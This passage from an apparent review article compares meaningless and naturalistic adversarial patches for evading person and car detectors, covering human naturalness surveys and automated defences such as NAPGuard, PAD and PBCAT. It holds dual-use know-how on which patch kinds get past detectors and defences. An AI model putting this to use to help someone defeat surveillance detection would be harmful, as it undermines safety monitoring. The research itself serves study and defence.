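Zhu and colleagues tested both kinds of patch on two detectors not used in training, SSD and Faster R-CNN, and measured mean AP over all object classes, not just people. The meaningless patch was trained on YOLOv5 and the naturalistic one on YOLOv4. On COCO, the two detectors averaged 35.5% AP with the meaningless patch, 42.8% with the naturalistic one and 51.9% with plain grey. On Pascal VOC, the averages were 27.5%, 31.2% and 42.6%. The meaningless patch lowered AP more on both datasets, but the difference could partly reflect the choice of YOLO model, which had a large effect in the *T-SEA* experiments.

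Transformer-based models seem to resist some transferred patches. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested patches that others had optimised against three older image classifiers. The patches reduced the accuracy of VGG-16, a convolutional network, from 78.30% to 46.45%, but reduced that of ViT-B/16, a transformer, only from 85.10% to 82.68%. Both models were classifiers and the patches were designed for classifiers, so detectors may behave differently.

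A transformer-based detector can still be very vulnerable to patches made for it. Zheng and colleagues attacked 11 detectors directly, and the lowest average AP, 4.56%, was on Deformable DETR, which is transformer-based. YOLOv7 was the most resistant, at 65.14%. These averages combine meaningless and naturalistic patches, so they don't show which kind works better on transformers. In tests by Lapid and colleagues, patches of both kinds made with true gradients barely affected another transformer-based detector, though the researchers used settings from older models.

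Zheng and colleagues' benchmark comes closest to a fair comparison of meaningless and naturalistic patches, because it uses the same photographs, placement rules and scoring for every method. In it, Thys and colleagues' meaningless patches left AP about 40 points lower than a naturalistic dog patch made with Hu and colleagues' method, which left AP at 73%. That dog may be an unusually weak example, because in Hu and colleagues' own main comparison, each of the six patches optimised against a single detector left that detector's AP between 9% and 42%. The benchmark also concentrates on white-box attacks, so it doesn't settle which kind transfers better.

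## What does recognisable content change for observers and defences?

A hiding patch can make a detector miss a person, and it can also escape the notice of people nearby, such as a guard who might stop the wearer. The AP and ASR figures so far measure only the effect on the detector. A patch that works in every frame may still attract the attention of everyone in the room, and one that looks like a harmless picture of a dog may fail to hide the wearer from the detector.

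Someone watching the detector's output may also notice more than the usual scores suggest. Researchers often ignore a box that overlaps the true one by less than half, but a guard would still see it on the screen. Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) measured the difference on computer-rendered people and Faster R-CNN in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*. The meaningless clothing texture of Hu, Huang and colleagues succeeded 99.98% of the time when only boxes with an overlap of at least 0.5 counted as detections, but only 21.73% of the time when an overlap of 0.1 was enough. For copies of a naturalistic patch spread over the clothes, the success rate fell from 67.40% to 43.66%.

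### How natural do people find the patches?

Researchers usually measure a patch's appearance by asking people to judge pictures of it. For *Adversarial Camouflage*, an early study of attacks on image classifiers, Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020) showed 130 people one image at a time and asked whether it was natural and realistic. Participants said yes to 19.0% of the images with an ordinary adversarial patch and 80.7% of those with a pattern in a natural style. The survey included three kinds of adversarial image but no unaltered photographs, so it's unclear how close 80.7% is to the score an ordinary photograph would get.

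Hu, Kung and colleagues ran two surveys of 24 people each. In the first, participants saw three of the team's naturalistic patches and 12 earlier patches in random order, and voted for every one they thought looked natural. Two of the naturalistic patches got votes from 66.7% and 75.0% of participants, while a patch by Thys and colleagues got 8.3%. A patch by Wu, Lim and colleagues got 50.0%, although their method doesn't reward a natural look. The sample was small, so the gap between 50.0% and 66.7% is only four people.

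The second survey mixed six naturalistic patches with six real images. All 24 participants voted for one of the real images, while 62.5% voted for one of the patches. Lin and colleagues later asked 114 people to rank images in groups of three. Their diffusion patches ranked higher than the earlier patches, and some participants placed them above real images.

The patch that looks most natural isn't necessarily the strongest. For *Diff-NAT*, Yan, Zou and colleagues asked 45 people to choose the four most natural of 16 patches. Their patch against YOLOv3 got the most votes, 34 (75.56%), and left that detector's AP at 22.87%. The patch that lowered AP furthest, to 4.37% on YOLOv2, got between 12 and 17 votes (27% to 38%). Random choices would have given each patch about 11 votes on average.

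The strongest patch was therefore only somewhat more popular than chance. But the scores are relative because each participant had exactly four votes, so someone could find a patch perfectly natural and still prefer four others. The survey also had no real photographs and no patch by Thys and colleagues, which would have provided high and low reference points for the scores. These two patches don't establish a trade-off between looks and strength either, since YOLOv2 may be easier to fool than YOLOv3. The GAN experiment by Hu, Kung and colleagues gives more direct evidence of a trade-off because all five patches targeted the same detector, but only ten people ranked them.

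### On a shirt or a car

A picture that looks natural by itself can look strange on clothing. Hu, Chu and colleagues point out that one dog's head on the front of a T-shirt is normal, but a shirt covered in copies of it is not. They designed a pattern that imitates ordinary camouflage fabric and asked 93 people to rate pictures of eight T-shirts, all with the same cut, from 1 (not natural at all) to 7 (very natural).

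The adversarial camouflage scored 4.89, significantly higher than five other adversarial patterns, one of which was a naturalistic patch repeated over the shirt. Two ordinary fabrics scored 6.08 and 5.05. Repeating the naturalistic patch probably lowered its score, and a single copy on the chest might have scored better.

The camouflage doesn't depict an object, so a pattern evidently can look fairly ordinary without recognisable content, as long as it resembles something people are used to seeing on clothes. That resemblance isn't what hides the wearer from the detector, though. In camera tests against Faster R-CNN, the optimised camouflage succeeded in 85.94% of frames and random camouflage in none. When Hu, Chu and colleagues gave the optimiser more control over the pattern, the attack became stronger but the pattern looked less like typical camouflage.

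The most thorough study of appearance, *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), used 2,688 car images generated in a driving simulator. Each car was clean, had ordinary decorative paint or carried one of five attacks, and the backgrounds, lighting, distances and camera angles varied. The 126 participants each viewed 320 images for 2.5 seconds apiece and rated how natural each looked from 1 to 5, while a device tracked their gaze.

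The most natural attack had an average rating of 2.77, compared with 3.93 for the clean car. Viewing conditions alone could raise an attack's rating by up to 34.73%, and attacks looked more natural from farther away. The choice of picture mattered less. Replacing the original pictures in three attacks with a cat, the most natural of the ten pictures tested, raised their ratings by 5% to 8%. The attacks' ranking could also change with the camera angle or distance, so showing participants only one view may give a misleading result.

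Two studies disagree about which attack looks most natural. In *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (2021), Wang, Liu and colleagues asked 106 people to rate rendered cars. They report a naturalness score of 60.4% for their own method and 43.4% for a rival, MeshAdv. But in the simulator study, MeshAdv was the most natural of five attacks, including theirs.

Their survey also tested whether people recognised the picture the camouflage was meant to contain. Participants chose one of seven classes or said they couldn't tell. They gave the intended answer 49.6% of the time for the new method and 27.4% to 36.6% for two others. Viewers therefore often don't see the intended picture in a pattern designed to be "meaningful".

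Papers often claim that an attack is inconspicuous without testing whether it is. Li, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 48 physical attacks and found 20 papers that called their attacks natural or stealthy. Eleven of the 20 reported no experiment to support the claim, and only five had tested it with people.

Even a good naturalness survey doesn't show that a patch would go unnoticed, because the participants know they are judging appearance. Outside a survey, people may ignore an ugly shirt or remember a pretty one. The gaze data come closest to measuring attention. Participants rated an attack as less natural when their gaze was more concentrated or stayed more on the car. But this is a correlation, and they were looking for anything unnatural. To test whether people notice a patch, researchers would need to give them another task, such as counting pedestrians, and afterwards ask what they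 remembered. They would also need to include ordinary printed shirts for comparison, since many of those are conspicuous too.

### What automated defences look for

Software can look for the patch even if people don't. Many defences first mark the suspicious part of an image, then blur it or paint over it and run the object detector on the result. They differ mainly in what they treat as suspicious.

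Some look for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, as local gradients smoothing does. Others, such as Jedi, look for high entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values in a region are:

H = −Σ pₖ · log₂(pₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of pixels with value k. A region of one colour has an entropy of 0, four equally common values give 2, and 256 give 8. Neither measure depends on whether the region depicts anything. A photograph of gravel could score highly on both, so a defence that relies on them may also blur harmless parts of a scene.

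Other defences train a network on examples of patches, much as a detector learns to find cars. Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard draw boxes around patches, while SAC marks their individual pixels. NutNet and DIFFender instead use generative models to find regions that differ from ordinary images. PAD uses a general-purpose segmentation model and looks for regions whose content doesn't fit their surroundings.

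### How well defences handle each kind of patch

Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defences on their benchmark of 94 types of patch and 94,000 images. The table shows the detectors' AP with six of those defences. I averaged the results for three meaningless attacks (the method of Thys and colleagues, *T-SEA*, and the clothing texture of Hu, Huang and colleagues) and two naturalistic ones (the GAN method of Hu, Kung and colleagues and the diffusion method of Lin and colleagues).

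| Defence | Meaningless, AP (%) | Gain | Naturalistic, AP (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | – | 72.4 | – |
| SAC | 53.3 | 15.0 | 72.4 | 0.1 |
| DIFFender | 53.1 | 14.8 | 69.8 | −2.6 |
| Ad-YOLO | 59.3 | 21.0 | 73.8 | 1.5 |
| PAD | 71.6 | 33.3 | 83.9 | 11.5 |
| NutNet | 73.5 | 35.2 | 80.9 | 8.6 |
| NAPGuard | 73.9 | 35.6 | 77.6 | 5.3 |

On average, the defences raise AP by 26 points against meaningless patches but by only 4 against naturalistic ones. Part of this difference is inevitable, because the naturalistic patches did less damage and so left less to repair. But the defences close about 42% of the gap to a perfect AP for meaningless patches and only 15% for naturalistic ones, so naturalistic patches do seem harder to counter.

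Meaningless patches are still the greater threat in this benchmark. With every defence in the table, average AP is lower under them than under the naturalistic patches. Looking natural helped the naturalistic patches get past the defences, but not enough to make up for their weaker attack. A stronger naturalistic patch could change this. The *Diff-NAT* patch against YOLOv2 is a more recent example, and a defender would want to know how much of its effect remains after a defence is applied.

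PAD raised AP most against the naturalistic patches. This may be because it compares content with its surroundings, and a dog's head on someone's chest is out of place however realistic it looks. But PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video. In camera tests, it also tended to misidentify people as patches and remove them.

### Is the natural look the problem, or the training data?

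Zheng and colleagues blame the defences' training data. Lin and colleagues had similarly suggested that SAC failed to find their patches because its training examples looked like noise.

To test this explanation, Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on their own, more varied collection. AP rose by an average of 15.09 points across seven attacks, but by only about 8 points for the two naturalistic ones. Much of the average gain came from two meaningless attacks that were absent from the new training data, for which AP rose by about 29 points. The largest gain was against patches by Wu, Lim and colleagues, where SAC's AP rose from 4.17% to 71.29%.

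The NAPGuard results support the explanation best. Before retraining, NAPGuard's AP ranged from 68.51% to 83.61% across the five attacks in the new training data. Afterwards, all five were between 85.10% and 86.31%, and the naturalistic patches no longer had a clear advantage. The weakness therefore seems to have come largely from gaps in the training data, not from anything that makes a natural picture undetectable.

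Retraining doesn't always work so well. When Lin and colleagues trained SAC further on 10,000 photographs containing their diffusion patches, the patches lost only a little of their effect. In the benchmark, retraining SAC raised AP against the same attack method from 68.50% to 76.48%. The two teams used different training sets, so the variety of patches or details of the training could explain the disagreement.

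### Finding a patch is not the same as recovering the person

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NAPGuard*, designed their defence specifically for naturalistic patches. They took YOLOv5, replaced its usual classes with the single class "patch", and trained it on a collection with 15 naturalistic patches and 10 others. Ordinary training gave an average AP of about 53% for finding the naturalistic patches and 72% for the rest. (AP here measures how well the software finds patches, so a higher figure is better for the defender.)

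NAPGuard then adds sharpened copies of the training images and penalises the network if its internal features differ between an image and its sharpened copy. Sharpening strengthens fine detail everywhere, so the patch stands out less and the network has to learn subtler cues. When NAPGuard processes a new image, it also blurs areas rich in natural detail. With both changes, AP was 91.00% for naturalistic patches and 90.26% for the others. Nearly all the improvement came from the new training, since the blurring alone added only about one point for naturalistic patches.

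Wu, Wang and colleagues based this design on the idea that a patch's adversarial features lie mainly in its high frequencies. The method's success doesn't confirm it, because sharpened copies also make the training data more varied, which could help by itself.

NAPGuard did less well in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues. The area it marked overlapped the true patch by 49% to 77% for the three meaningless attacks, but by 11% and 35% for the two naturalistic ones. The two sets of results use different measures, but they suggest that NAPGuard had learned to detect the patches in its own collection better than naturalistic patches in general.

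A defence can also work without locating the patch precisely. The regions NutNet marked overlapped the *T-SEA* patches by only 18%, yet it raised AP by 31 points. Of the defences Zheng and colleagues compared, NutNet allowed the fewest successful attacks, although NAPGuard located patches best. A defence may need to disrupt only part of the pattern, and one that covers the whole patch can still fail if it covers too much of the person.

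A defender should also count false alarms. If a network learns to associate a picture of a dog on someone's chest with attacks, it might blur harmless shirts. Photographs of people in ordinary printed clothes would be the best test of this.

### Defences that don't look for a patch

Certified defences guarantee a correct result whatever the patch looks like, as long as the attack stays within set limits, such as a maximum size and number of patches. However, they recovered less AP than defences without a guarantee in the benchmark's tests with one *T-SEA* patch. The two certified defences raised YOLOv3's AP from 32.20% to about 69%, while NutNet and NAPGuard, which offer no guarantee, raised it to about 87%.

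Adversarial training instead makes the detector harder to fool. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on photographs in which each object had a 50% chance of carrying a patch. They divided each patch into 64 small squares and kept the half where changes had the largest effect on the detector's error. They also added a faint perturbation to the whole image. Training on patches alone did not help against the method of Thys and colleagues, with an AP of 35.4% compared with 37.3% for an ordinary Faster R-CNN. Adding the faint perturbation raised AP to 72.8%, and choosing the squares by their effect raised it to 77.6%. On photographs without patches, AP fell only from 96.2% to 95.4%.

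The full method also helped against adversarial clothes, though its training included nothing like them. The next table compares the meaningless texture of Hu, Huang and colleagues with the natural-looking camouflage of Hu, Chu and colleagues. In each case, the attacker optimised the pattern against the detector in that row, with its new training already in place.

| Detector | Texture, ordinary training | Texture, *PBCAT* | Camouflage, ordinary training | Camouflage, *PBCAT* |
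|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.2 | 60.2 | 0.3 | 56.4 |
| FCOS | 0.0 | 55.1 | 0.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | 0.3 | 16.8 | 2.8 | 56.8 |

The natural-looking pattern has no consistent advantage. It is stronger against the hardened FCOS but much weaker against the hardened DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector. Neither pattern shows an object, so the comparison concerns a natural look and not recognisable content. Li, Zhu and colleagues also tried a naturalistic patch by Hu, Kung and colleagues. It had almost no effect, but it was made for another detector. To find out whether recognisable content helps against this kind of defence, researchers would have to optimise patches with and without such content against the hardened detector.
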